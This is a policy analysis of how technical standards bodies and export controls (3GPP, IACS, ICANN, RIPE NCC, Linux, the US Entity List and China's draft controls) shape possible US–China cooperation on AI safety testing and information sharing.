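6G could still split into rival standards, but so far it is heading toward a single one. In June 2026, 3GPP published a timetable that leads to the first 6G standard in 2029, according to Xinhua's *财经聚焦｜标准研制加速冲刺，6G还有多远* (2026). That November, a declaration at a Chinese industry conference called for a single global standard within 3GPP and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The Qualcomm executive Montojo (2026) writes in *Building the 6G standard* that 3GPP has also based 6G's radio link on 5G technology. This carries existing patents into 6G and makes a fresh start more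 expensive.

The US government is organising its allies at the same time. In July its telecommunications agency, NTIA, launched a 6G initiative with more than 20 "trusted partner governments" (NTIA, 2026). A senior Commerce Department official has urged allies to coordinate on equipment (Keith, 2026, *Commerce Official Dabbar Says Allies Must Coordinate on 6G Equipment*). Without writing a separate standard, such a group could vote together inside 3GPP or buy only from one another. Several countries already exclude Huawei's equipment from 5G networks that follow specifications Huawei helped to write. Disputes over radio spectrum and network design could still divide 6G, according to an analyst cited in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says* (Tomás, 2026).

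### The cost of a separate system

| | Colour television | Wi-Fi security | Mobile telephony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Both blocs sat on one intergovernmental committee | China stayed in ISO after losing the vote | Chinese and Western firms work together in 3GPP |
| Adoption | Countries chose three systems | ISO adopted 802.11i; China refused it as a national standard | One main standard since 4G |
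| Implementation | Manufacturers built sets for each system | Manufacturers used 802.11i and added WAPI for China | Manufacturers build for the common standard |
| Verification | A set shows a colour picture or doesn't | A device connects or doesn't | A phone connects or doesn't |
| Cost of a separate system | Low | High for portable devices | Very high |

The cost of a separate system explains the different outcomes better than verification or political hostility does. It was high where people carried devices across borders, where manufacturers needed a world market to recover their costs, and where each side depended on the other's patents. Verification was easy in all three cases, including the one that split, so it cannot explain the difference. Political hostility cannot explain it either, because it was severe in 2019 and did not break up 3GPP. Three cases can't prove that cost was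 the reason, and they differ in other ways. For instance, governments decided television standards, while firms ran 3GPP.

### Do any AI safety practices have this property?

For an AI safety practice to spread as mobile standards did, a developer that departed from it would have to lose something at once, simply because its practice differed from everyone else's. Skipping evaluations carries no such penalty, because a model that nobody has tested for help with biological weapons answers questions and runs in customers' software just as well as one that has passed every test. A developer that breaks a promise to hold back a dangerous model even gains customers. The penalty for being different is smaller than it was in television, where broadcasters at least had to buy converters.

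Rivals would gain something from using the same formats for test scores and incident reports, but the loss from a mismatch is small, and researchers can usually translate one format into another. Rivals could stop using shared formats as easily as they could agree on them.

Labels that identify AI-generated images resemble Wi-Fi and telephone standards more closely. A label is useful only if other companies' software can read it, so developers gain by choosing the same one. But an image without a label still opens normally, so a developer that omits labels loses nothing unless large platforms refuse its images.

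Telecommunications has had the same difficulty with security. Ten Oever, in PITG's *The Geopolitics Behind Your Phone's Signal* (2025), reports that known flaws in telecoms standards often remain for years, and that participants have blocked or ignored even simple fixes. He suspects that Western intelligence agencies benefit from the delay. A phone with a known flaw still connects, so the need for compatibility does not push anyone to repair it, and can slow repairs because a change may cut off older equipment.

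The most promising candidate is a check built into the connection. Mobile networks reject phones that cannot prove their identity. Under the protocols that let AI agents use tools and deal with one another, companies could likewise reject any agent that cannot show who is responsible for it. A developer that left out the check would lose access immediately, and nobody would need to inspect its laboratory. This would work between the United States and China only if their agents did a lot of business with each other. If they mostly served separate markets, each side could run its own system as cheaply as the television broadcasters did.

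An identity check also does not show whether the developer tested its model for dangerous abilities. A protocol could require a signed certificate of such tests, but both sides would have to trust whoever signed it. The United States objected when China made access to its Wi-Fi market depend on 11 Chinese companies, and China would have the same reason to object to a list of American testers.

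## Bodies that expelled or kept Russian members after 2022

Huawei kept its place in 3GPP after the US government listed it, when the US and China were rivals but not at war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put private bodies under more pressure, because Western governments imposed heavy sanctions within weeks. The main association of ship certifiers expelled its Russian member, while the organisations that coordinate internet names and addresses refused to cut Russia off. Linux developers removed some Russian colleagues, but not until 2024.

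### Ship certification

A classification society writes technical rules for ships, checks that builders follow them, and surveys each ship throughout its working life. Some governments also authorise societies to issue safety certificates on their behalf. A shipowner needs a society's certificate to get insurance and enter ports, as Marine Link's *Russia Dropped from Ship Certification Body as Sanctions Bite* (2022) explains.

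The leading societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which sets common technical standards and is legally based in Britain. Its members certify more than 90 percent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping had been a member for more than 50 years.

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) expelled the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in March 2022. According to the register's *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022), the IACS chair proposed the expulsion on 10 March, and the members approved it by secret ballot the next day. The IACS charter required the agreement of at least 75 percent of members, or nine of the 12. The register reported that three-quarters voted in favour. If that figure is exact, one fewer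 vote in favour would have blocked the expulsion.

IACS cited sanctions in Britain and outside legal advice when it withdrew the Russian Register's membership, which it called "no longer tenable". Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022) reproduces the statement, which did not name a rule that required expulsion or criticise the register's work. The register called the decision a breach of the charter and announced an appeal. It also said the IACS council had acknowledged that the register was still competent.

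Several members were already cutting ties with Russia. The British and Norwegian societies announced their withdrawal around the time of the vote. The American Bureau of Shipping followed on 14 March, saying it strictly obeyed US sanctions law (ABS, 2022).

At least one remaining member certified ships linked to Russia. By June 2022 the Indian society had certified more than 80 ships managed by a Dubai subsidiary of Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, according to Insurance Journal's *Russian Oil Tankers Get Their Safety Certification From India via Dubai Company* (2022). The society said it had not certified any ship that Russian companies owned, flagged or managed. IACS said its members' commercial work was not a matter for the association.

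American sanctions had more effect on the Indian society than the expulsion did. Verma, Saul and Stolyarov (2024) reported that in February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned 14 tankers the society had certified, and that by May the society had dropped 12 of them. All 12 moved to the Russian register.

The European Union also used certification to restrict Russian shipping. From April 2023 it barred ships certified by the Russian register from its ports, with exceptions for emergencies and some cargoes, according to PortNews' *RS publishes statement in connection with the EU Council sanctions* (2022). Lloyd's List estimated that these ships would lose 9% of their activity (*Russia-classed fleet to lose 9% of activity following EU ban*, 2022). PortNews reported that Russia responded to the sanctions by giving foreign classification societies 12 months' notice that it was ending their agreements.

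Russian insurers replaced much of the Western cover, and a state-controlled company became the main reinsurer of Russian ships. By 2026 Lloyd's List was describing Russia's "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers that carry its sanctioned oil, as a parallel maritime system. The expulsion contributed to this split, but sanctions on Russian oil probably contributed much more.

### What inspectors still learn about Russian-certified ships

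Port inspectors still collect and publish safety information about these ships. Under an agreement called the Paris MoU, maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships and detain dangerous ones. The Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026) gives results for each society.

| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions attributed to the society |
|---|---|---|
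| DNV (Norway) | 18,350 | 26 |
| China Classification Society | 1,360 | 4 |
| Russian Maritime Register of Shipping | 146 | 0 |

The Russian result is less reassuring than it looks. Even if 1 percent of inspections of such ships should lead to a detention, there is a nearly one-in-four chance that 146 inspections would produce none. The EU's port ban also keeps most of these ships away from the inspectors. Before the ban, they made more than 1,000 voyages to EU ports every quarter.

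The Russian register also lost its place in the association where the leading societies agree on technical standards. Its staff still attend meetings of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, according to the Association of Reintegration of Crimea, a Ukrainian group that objects to their presence. Contact therefore continues through an intergovernmental body, although the private association ended it. The inspection figures do not indicate whether societies still pass on a ship's survey history when the ship joins or leaves the Russian register.

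### Internet names and addresses

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, coordinates the world's domain names. On 28 February 2022 Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked it to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, and to help revoke the security certificates of websites that used them. He also called for shutting down the root servers in Russia, which help computers find the right address for a domain name.

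ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. He said that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that its globally agreed policies did not let it disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative. For these domains, it mainly checks requests from within the country concerned. Marby wrote that acting on one country's request against another would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system (Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*).

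Ukraine also asked RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam organisation that registers internet addresses for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses. RIPE NCC (2022) refused on 10 March, citing Dutch law, its lack of a mandate and a practical concern. The registry records who holds each block of addresses, but network operators decide whose traffic to carry. Deleting the Russian entries would probably not have disconnected Russia at once, but it would have made it harder for operators everywhere to identify where traffic came from and decide what to block.

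RIPE NCC still had to obey EU sanctions. When a member is sanctioned, RIPE NCC freezes the registration of that member's addresses, so the member cannot acquire more or transfer those it has. The member keeps its contract and can continue using its addresses.

In 2022 the EU exempted funds and resources strictly necessary for electronic communications from its financial restrictions on Russia. The Dutch authorities confirmed in April 2023 that the exemption covered internet addresses, according to Fragkouli's *A Note on Our Latest Sanctions Transparency Report*. RIPE NCC then restored normal service to 34 members and 15 other address holders.

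By July 2026 RIPE NCC had restrictions on 41 address holders, 32 of them Iranian and only four Russian (RIPE NCC, 2026). Three of the four Russian holders were restricted because they had not cooperated with its checks or could not supply the required documents. The checks are also a burden. Screening had produced 2,172 possible matches with sanctions lists, most of them false alarms, and RIPE NCC must treat each one as sanctioned until staff have cleared it.

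Neutrality also had drawbacks for Ukraine. Ukrinform complained in *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses* that Russian organisations could use seized Ukrainian addresses to disguise cyberattacks. RIPE NCC offered a way to lock addresses against fraudulent transfers but refused a Ukrainian request to exclude Russians from the discussion of a permanent policy.

RIPE NCC's registry data remained available to both sides, but some personal cooperation ended. RIPE NCC had founded a group where Russian, Ukrainian and other network operators from the region met. The group's leaders resigned after the invasion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *RIPE NCC's Eurasia Network Operators Group essentially disbanded*.

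### Linux

Programmers around the world develop the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers and Android phones. Anyone may propose a change, and maintainers, each responsible for part of the code, decide which changes to pass on. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, removed 11 Russian programmers from the official list of maintainers, according to The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project*. His only explanation was "various compliance requirements".

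James Bottomley, a kernel developer with no official role in the decision, explained the reason a few days later in *Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer* (2024). The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans generally may not do business. Anyone whose employer was on the list, or belonged to a company on it, could no longer be a maintainer. Bottomley explained that Linux's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. He apologised for how the developers had handled the removals. *Dismissed Linux maintainers*, from heise online, reported that a maintainer could return by proving that his employer was not on the list.

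Serge Semin, one of the removed maintainers, wrote that his motivation to contribute as a volunteer had "simply vanished" (*Official statement regarding recent Greg’ commit 6e90b675cf942e from Serge Semin*). Russia's digital ministry called the removals discrimination and announced plans for an "alternative structure" with countries willing to cooperate, according to The Record's *Russia says it might build its own Linux community*. Such a group could copy the existing public code, but it would have to maintain its own version or keep importing changes from the main one.

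Other developers immediately raised the case of China. Jiaxun Yang pointed out that Huawei appeared in OFAC's search tool, although not on the SDN list. Bottomley replied that his rule of thumb, until lawyers told him otherwise, was "not on the SDN list, not a problem". Under that rule, Huawei's engineers had no immediate reason to leave. Another participant argued that American rules might differ for Huawei because China was not attacking Taiwan. Hantong Chen (2024) rejected that distinction and warned of a climate of fear among developers from countries out of favour with Washington.

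Three months after the removals, the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, published guidance titled *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025). The Foundation wrote that OFAC had never clearly explained how its sanctions applied to open-source software, but thought that an exemption for "informational materials" probably covered existing code. If a programmer at a sanctioned company sends an unsolicited fix for a memory bug, a maintainer may therefore review, improve and use it. But the maintainer should not discuss the fix with the programmer, because OFAC might regard the conversation as a service to the company.

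Sanctioned Russian firms can still report security flaws to Linux and download the fixes, but maintainers have to stop discussing the flaws with them, which makes difficult ones harder to understand. Nobody has measured how many fixes this has delayed or prevented. Removing 11 people probably did limited damage to such a large project, though it could matter more for the code they knew best.

### Why the outcomes differed

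| | IACS | ICANN | RIPE NCC | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Britain | United States | Netherlands | No single legal seat; infrastructure in the United States |
| Exposure to sanctions | Cited British sanctions | Asked to act by Ukraine, not by a US sanctions order | EU sanctions, later with an exemption | US sanctions on maintainers' employers |
| Members' voting power | 75 percent could expel a member | No vote; existing policy gave no power to disconnect a country | No vote; policy and Dutch law set the limits | No vote; a senior maintainer changed the list |
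| Dependence on governments | High: governments decide whose certificates to accept | Low in daily work | Moderate: needed a ruling on the exemption | Low, apart from obeying the law |
| Harm to those who stayed | Small | Potentially severe loss of trust in a shared system | Less reliable data for every operator | Loss of some expertise |
| Outcome | Expelled the Russian register | Kept Russia's domains | Kept Russian members, with some restrictions | Removed 11 maintainers |

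A body's legal seat determines whose sanctions it must obey, but those sanctions may not apply to a particular member, so the seat alone does not explain these outcomes. ICANN and most of Linux's infrastructure are in the United States, but only Linux removed anyone. WANO has its main office in London and kept its Moscow centre.

The harm an expulsion would do to those who stay influences both the body's decision and the law. European governments had a reason to exempt communications because their own citizens and companies use the same networks. They had less reason to protect the Russian register, since the other classification societies could certify most of the world's ships without it. IACS had 12 members again by early 2026 and still covered more than 90 percent of cargo tonnage, according to Maritime Professional's *IACS Announces Alex Gregg-Smith as Next Chair*.

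Voting rules mattered only where the law left members a choice. Four IACS members could have blocked the Russian register's expulsion by voting against it, though the association's lawyers might then have advised suspending the register anyway. Linux maintainers would have had to obey American law even if all of them had wanted to keep their Russian colleagues.

### An American body with Chinese members

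An AI safety body incorporated in the United States would be in much the same position as Linux. If the Treasury put a Chinese developer on the SDN list, the body would have to stop most dealings with it, even if the other members objected. The same would apply to an unlisted developer if listed owners together held at least half of it. The penalties apply even to people who break the rules unknowingly, so a cautious body might exclude more firms than the law requires.

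The SDN list is separate from the Entity List, whose restrictions generally do not apply to published technology. A Chinese company on the Entity List can therefore still take part in open work.

Under the Linux Foundation's reading of the law, a sanctioned AI developer could probably still send the body an unsolicited warning about a dangerous flaw in a model, but the body's American staff could not safely ask which model was involved or how to reproduce the failure. This limit would matter more for AI than it does for software, because AI incidents are often hard to understand without such questions, whereas a software patch often contains everything a maintainer needs.

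The body could prepare for this by publishing its safety advice, so that an excluded company can still read it. It could also ask the Treasury in advance to exempt safety information. RIPE NCC waited until 2023 for confirmation of an exemption that the EU introduced in 2022, and a dangerous AI incident would require a faster answer.

Moving the body to another country would reduce but not end its exposure to American sanctions. RIPE NCC is not required to follow US sanctions, but it checks the American list because Dutch banks consider it when handling payments. The Indian classification society dropped Russian tankers after the US Treasury sanctioned them, even though India's government had avoided condemning the invasion.

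Chinese companies are much less likely to face a general exclusion because of China's importance to world trade. China's classification society stayed in IACS and was the fifth largest in the world by tonnage in November 2025, according to iMarine's *2025 Top 10 Classification Societies Revealed*. Paris MoU inspectors checked nine times as many Chinese ships as Russian ones. If Western ports refused Chinese ships, Western importers would suffer. The Polish classification society has signed a cooperation agreement with the Chinese one, according to Hansa's *Polish Register of Shipping cooperates with CCS*.

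This argument is persuasive for shipping but weaker for an AI safety body. Western ports need Chinese ships, but American AI companies could lose the Chinese members of a safety committee without losing any trade. A government can also exclude China from a sensitive activity while trade continues. According to PolicyRisk, US law already bars the government from delegating inspections of offshore facilities to a Chinese classification society.

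The argument also depends on relations staying roughly as they are. Russia supplied much of Europe's energy before 2022, but that did not prevent sanctions after it invaded Ukraine. A war over Taiwan could lead Washington to accept losses it now avoids, and an American safety body might then have to remove its Chinese members within days.

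## US and Chinese export controls and the AI firms they cover

Several of China's leading AI organisations are on the American government's Entity List, but that does not stop them from joining an American technical body. Unlike the Treasury's SDN list, the Entity List restricts only what others may send to a company. American firms can therefore sit on a safety committee with a listed Chinese developer, but must be careful what they tell it.

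### What listing forbids

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Anyone sending a listed firm an item covered by the EAR usually needs a licence. For most listed firms, BIS's default is to refuse the licence.

Technology can be exported in a conversation, because BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats an oral or written exchange of technology with a foreign person as a release. Letting a visitor look at equipment also counts if it reveals controlled technology. The rules apply to American technology anywhere in the world, so engineers from California cannot avoid them by meeting Huawei's staff in Geneva. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

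A listed firm may still pay membership fees, attend meetings, vote and hold office. American export law also lets it share what it knows, because the EAR cover only what Americans send out. If a listed Chinese laboratory warns an American company about a flaw in its model, the company can read the warning but may need a licence to send a detailed reply.

| Organisation | Main AI work | Listed | Reason BIS gave |
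|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Chips and models | May 2019 | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran |
| SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek | Face and speech recognition | October 2019 | Surveillance and repression in Xinjiang |
| Cambricon | Chips | December 2022 | Support for China's military modernisation |
| Biren, Moore Threads | Chips | October 2023 | Advanced chips with military uses |
| Zhipu AI | Language models | January 2025 | Support for China's military modernisation |
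| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Research on large models | March 2025 | Support for China's military modernisation |

None of these decisions concerned the safety of a model, so a developer cannot get off the list by testing its models more carefully. BIS listed Zhipu eight months after the company signed the Seoul safety commitments, and the Beijing Academy a year after it hosted Western safety researchers. The list includes some of the Chinese organisations that have been most willing to discuss safety with foreigners. BIS did not add Alibaba or DeepSeek, two of the country's best-known model developers, in any of the rounds in the table.

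A listing generally applies only to the companies BIS names. In September 2025 BIS broadened this to include any company at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. If BIS lets the suspension lapse after that, an AI safety body will need to find out who owns its Chinese members.

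### Rules for standards work, 2019 to 2024

Engineers in a standards group discuss a great deal of unpublished technology, so Huawei's listing on 16 May 2019 immediately caused trouble. Six days later, BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep developing 5G standards with Huawei in a recognised standards body. It extended the licence until August 2020 (BIS 2024, introduction to the current rule on standards).

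The confusion also affected academic journals. In late May 2019 the IEEE, which publishes research as well as Wi-Fi standards, told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers. It feared that showing them unpublished manuscripts would count as an export. The China Computer Federation suspended its ties with one of the IEEE's societies in protest. The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Under the EAR, a manuscript already counted as published once its author had sent it to reviewers intending to make it public. The IEEE had probably restricted more than the law required, as cautious organisations tend to do when the penalties are severe.

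In June 2020 BIS replaced the temporary licence with a rule that let American companies release certain low-level technology to Huawei and its affiliates inside a "standards organization", which BIS defined narrowly. The rule did not cover other listed firms, and American engineers often could not tell whether any were present, because standards bodies generally identify the country behind a proposal but not each participant's employer.

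BIS later concluded that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies" because they were unsure about the controls, including how they applied when listed firms other than Huawei were present. It also found that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. BIS did not count the companies or meetings affected, and much of its evidence came from organisations that wanted looser rules. But an agency that enforces export controls has little reason to exaggerate their harm. Chen's finding that American firms lost influence in 3GPP relative to Huawei also supports the conclusion.

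A third rule, in September 2022, extended the permission to more kinds of software and to most listed firms, but it applied only to those listed under the Entity List's main provision. Between June 2020 and July 2024, BIS added more than 400 organisations under other provisions, and American companies still needed licences to exchange technology with them. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

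Other commenters raised security concerns. One told BIS that listed firms, if excluded, might develop competing standards and withhold the vulnerabilities they discovered. Another said its organisation was losing the chance to receive urgent information about cyber incidents and threats because the rule did not cover that kind of exchange. Both commenters were interested parties, and BIS did not cite a case in which a firm had withheld a vulnerability, but it accepted that limits on sharing had implications for national security.

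The July 2024 rule was the most permissive because it removed qualifying releases from the EAR altogether, instead of authorizing companies to release certain technology to certain firms. The exclusion applies regardless of which firm receives the information or which provision BIS used to list that firm. BIS also clarified that the exclusion covers work done after a standard is published, including tests of whether products conform to it.

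### What section 734.10 requires

The exclusion now stands in section 734.10(b) of the EAR. A release of technology or software falls outside the EAR if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is for a standards-related activity, meaning the development, adoption or application of a standard. This includes interpreting and maintaining the standard and checking whether products conform to it.
2. The item is not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of more sensitive items, or is on it for anti-terrorism reasons only. Specified encryption technology also qualifies.
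3. The standard is already published, or the participants intend to publish it.

BIS uses the code EAR99 for items covered by the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List. These items usually need no licence for an ordinary foreign customer but do for a listed firm, so the second condition is more useful than it first appears. The text in force on 17 August 2026 differs from the 2024 version only in that BIS added some spacecraft software and technology to the permitted items in October 2024. BIS has added nothing specific to AI.

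The regulation defines a standard broadly, as any document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes for common and repeated use. A shared procedure for testing AI models would easily fit. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* points out that whether the exclusion applies depends on the activity, not the kind of organisation. A new consortium of AI companies could therefore use it without official recognition. The Linux Foundation suggests that participants record their intention to publish, for instance in meeting minutes.

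Standards work can stay confidential. Commenters told BIS about "plugfests", private sessions where competing companies connect unreleased products and exchange the details they need to fix mismatches. The Linux Foundation believes that BIS accepted these sessions as standards-related. By analogy, two AI developers could privately compare how they ran a published test, as long as they kept to the test and did not discuss their models more generally.

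### Four AI disclosures

Much safety information is not subject to the EAR, so a company should first check whether its information is controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. A company can freely share anything outside that definition or already published. It needs section 734.10 only for the rest. The table shows how the rules would likely apply to an American company making each disclosure to a listed Chinese firm.

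| Disclosure | Do the EAR cover it? | Does section 734.10 free it? |
|---|---|---|
| A draft benchmark meant for publication | Yes for unpublished test software; often not for the questions | Usually |
| Unpublished results of a dangerous-capability evaluation | Probably not for scores; often for methods and transcripts | Only if the exchange serves a public standard |
| A jailbreak report in a closed group | Unsettled | Probably for a flaw in a shared protocol; doubtful for a flaw in one company's model |
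| Model weights | Probably, unless the developer has published them | Perhaps on paper, but few companies would rely on it |

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. The software that runs the test is normally EAR99, so it meets the second condition, and a plan to publish the benchmark as a common test meets the third. Questions kept secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers may still qualify, because the participants use them to apply a published standard, but the regulation does not mention secret test material. Some biological and hacking questions would fail the second condition. For example, an answer key that explained how to produce a listed pathogen could itself be technology that BIS controls for reasons other than terrorism.

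If an American company tells Zhipu that its unreleased model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks, the number is probably not technology, because it does not help Zhipu build or operate anything. A full report could be, since it may describe the prompts and supporting software that drew out the model's best performance, and Zhipu could use both to improve its own model. Transcripts may also contain working methods of attack. Section 734.10 could cover the parts that were not on the Commerce Control List if the companies were developing a public standard for such evaluations, but not if they simply wanted to reassure each other.

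This distinction complicates verification. A bare score is the easiest result to share, but the other company cannot see how the tester obtained it, which makes it the hardest to trust. The details that would make the score credible are more likely to need a licence.

Lawyers have more room to disagree about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The EAR arguably do not cover a prompt anyone can type, because it is not necessary to develop or use a model. But a full report explaining why the safeguard failed and how to repair it could count as information for developing safeguards. Reports shared only within a closed group do not count as published, because they are not available to the public.

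The Linux Foundation reads section 734.10 as covering the disclosure of security vulnerabilities when the disclosure helps companies comply with a standard. On that reading, the section would cover disclosing a flaw in a published protocol for AI agents. But the regulation does not mention vulnerabilities, and most jailbreaks affect one company's model rather than a standard. BIS's separate controls on hacking tools exempt reports to the people responsible for fixing a flaw, though the exemption only removes the report from a stricter category. The report could still be classified as EAR99, and sending it to a listed firm would then require a licence.

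A safety body could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a standard for reporting jailbreaks. Members that exchanged confidential reports under it could then argue that they were applying a published standard. BIS might regard that argument as a pretext, so the body should ask BIS for a written opinion before relying on it.

Chinese members would also be restricted, because Chinese rules in force since September 2021 forbid sharing information about undisclosed vulnerabilities in network products with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. If a jailbreak counts as such a vulnerability, a Chinese company could warn the American developer but not the rest of an international group.

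### Model weights and hosted models

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a new category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but the category remained in the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed it on 19 November 2026.

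Its removal did not make unpublished weights free to export. They are probably still software or technology under the EAR, in the residual EAR99 category, so a company would need a licence to send them to Huawei or Zhipu. However, EAR99 items can meet the second condition of section 734.10, which weights in category 4E091 could not. Read literally, the section might now let an American developer give a listed Chinese laboratory its weights to test against a published standard. BIS would surely question whether the standard was the real purpose. The legal question is unlikely to arise, because the developer would be handing a competitor its most valuable property.

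Testers usually work with a model on the developer's servers and never receive its weights. BIS had long treated remote computing as a service, not an export, in advisory opinions going back to 2009. But a Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 required a licence to export two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

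It is still disputed whether access to a hosted model is an export. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the June controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The directive covered foreigners of every nationality, so even testers from an allied government would have needed a licence. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns. A company planning a joint test still has to allow for another sudden directive.

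The episode may also discourage companies from reporting jailbreaks. According to Masnick, who writes about technology policy for Techdirt, the directive followed a jailbreak that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported to the government. If so, a developer that shares a jailbreak with other companies runs the risk that one of them will report it to the government, which may then restrict the model. Rival companies would have an additional motive to report it.

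### Listed firms in open-source foundations

Huawei works alongside American companies in two foundations that maintain shared AI software. The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to manage tools for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Its best-known project is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models to outside software and data. Huawei and the computer maker Lenovo belong to the second membership tier, Gold. The eight founding members of the top tier, Platinum, were all American and included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

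In Linux Foundation projects of this kind, each top-tier member normally appoints a director, and lower-tier members jointly elect a few. Huawei therefore has less formal power than Anthropic or OpenAI. The directors mainly control the budget and admit new projects, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. A Huawei engineer with good proposals can influence the protocol without a board seat.

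The PyTorch Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, oversees the software that most researchers use to build and train neural networks. In September 2026 its members included Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group. Huawei had joined in 2023 as a premier member, which gave it a seat on the governing board. Huawei and Cambricon make AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and they will sell more of them if PyTorch runs well on them. Western chip makers have the same interest. As with mobile telephony, a company that used a separate system would lose access to much of the world's software.

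These firms can take part because the work is public. The EAR do not cover software or technology that its owner has released to the public without limits on sharing. Once a maintainer posts a patch on a public website, it counts as published, and Huawei can read it on the same terms as anyone else. Encryption code must meet extra conditions.

The exemption for published work applies to the code and the public discussion around it, but not to everything members tell one another. If an Nvidia engineer privately explained an unreleased chip to someone at Cambricon, their companies' membership in PyTorch would not make the conversation legal. Open-source projects largely avoid this problem by discussing their work in public. Safety researchers often cannot, because publishing an unpatched jailbreak or a method for making a pathogen is dangerous.

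Some security practices spread through these foundations. In January 2025, PyTorch changed how it opens model files by default, to block most hidden programs that could attack the user's computer. Every developer who installed the new version, including those in China, received this protection unless they turned it off. The Model Context Protocol advises developers to let a person refuse an agent's request to use a tool. This advice spreads less reliably because developers can ignore it and still connect to other companies' software.

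The PyTorch change did well on all four steps. Chinese companies belong to the foundation, they use its software, the new version changes what their computers do, and anyone can inspect the code. It succeeded because users want to protect their own computers and the safeguard is little burden to them. Neither foundation requires its members to test models for dangerous capabilities or to delay releasing a model that fails. A software default could make such tests easier to run, but companies could still ignore a bad result.

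### China's draft controls

China is also developing controls that could restrict cooperation. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

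The draft already affects companies, which must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The final rules could be looser or stricter, and their effect will depend largely on how quickly officials handle applications.

An outside laboratory could still test a restricted Chinese model through its ordinary online service, and it could download an open model and examine it freely. But a developer would probably need a Chinese licence to install a restricted, unpublished model on a foreign tester's computers. Testers want this access for some of the most serious risks because it lets them study the model's internal workings or see what it does without its safeguards. Like American controls, China's would therefore interfere most with the deepest tests.

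Both governments exempt published material from export controls, so public benchmarks, published standards and open models can move between the two countries with few legal obstacles. Private bodies can rely on this exemption to cooperate, but it excludes much of the information that would let one side verify the other's conduct.

### Remote access to American chips

The American rule that removed the category for model weights also restricted remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said this restriction was meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. Unlike the Entity List, the rule applies to every company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including developers that BIS has never listed.

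Morrison Foerster explains that a company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. BIS measures this in total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The threshold is 12 million. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals

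12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Most joint tests would fall far below the threshold. A test on 64 H100s would use about 1 million units, or 8 percent of it. But BIS adds up everything a data centre provides to Chinese companies, and it counts linked data centres together. An operator that already rented out 720 H100s to Chinese customers would cross the threshold by adding 64 for the test. Operators already above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Some may prefer to turn away Chinese customers, including those who only want to run a safety test.

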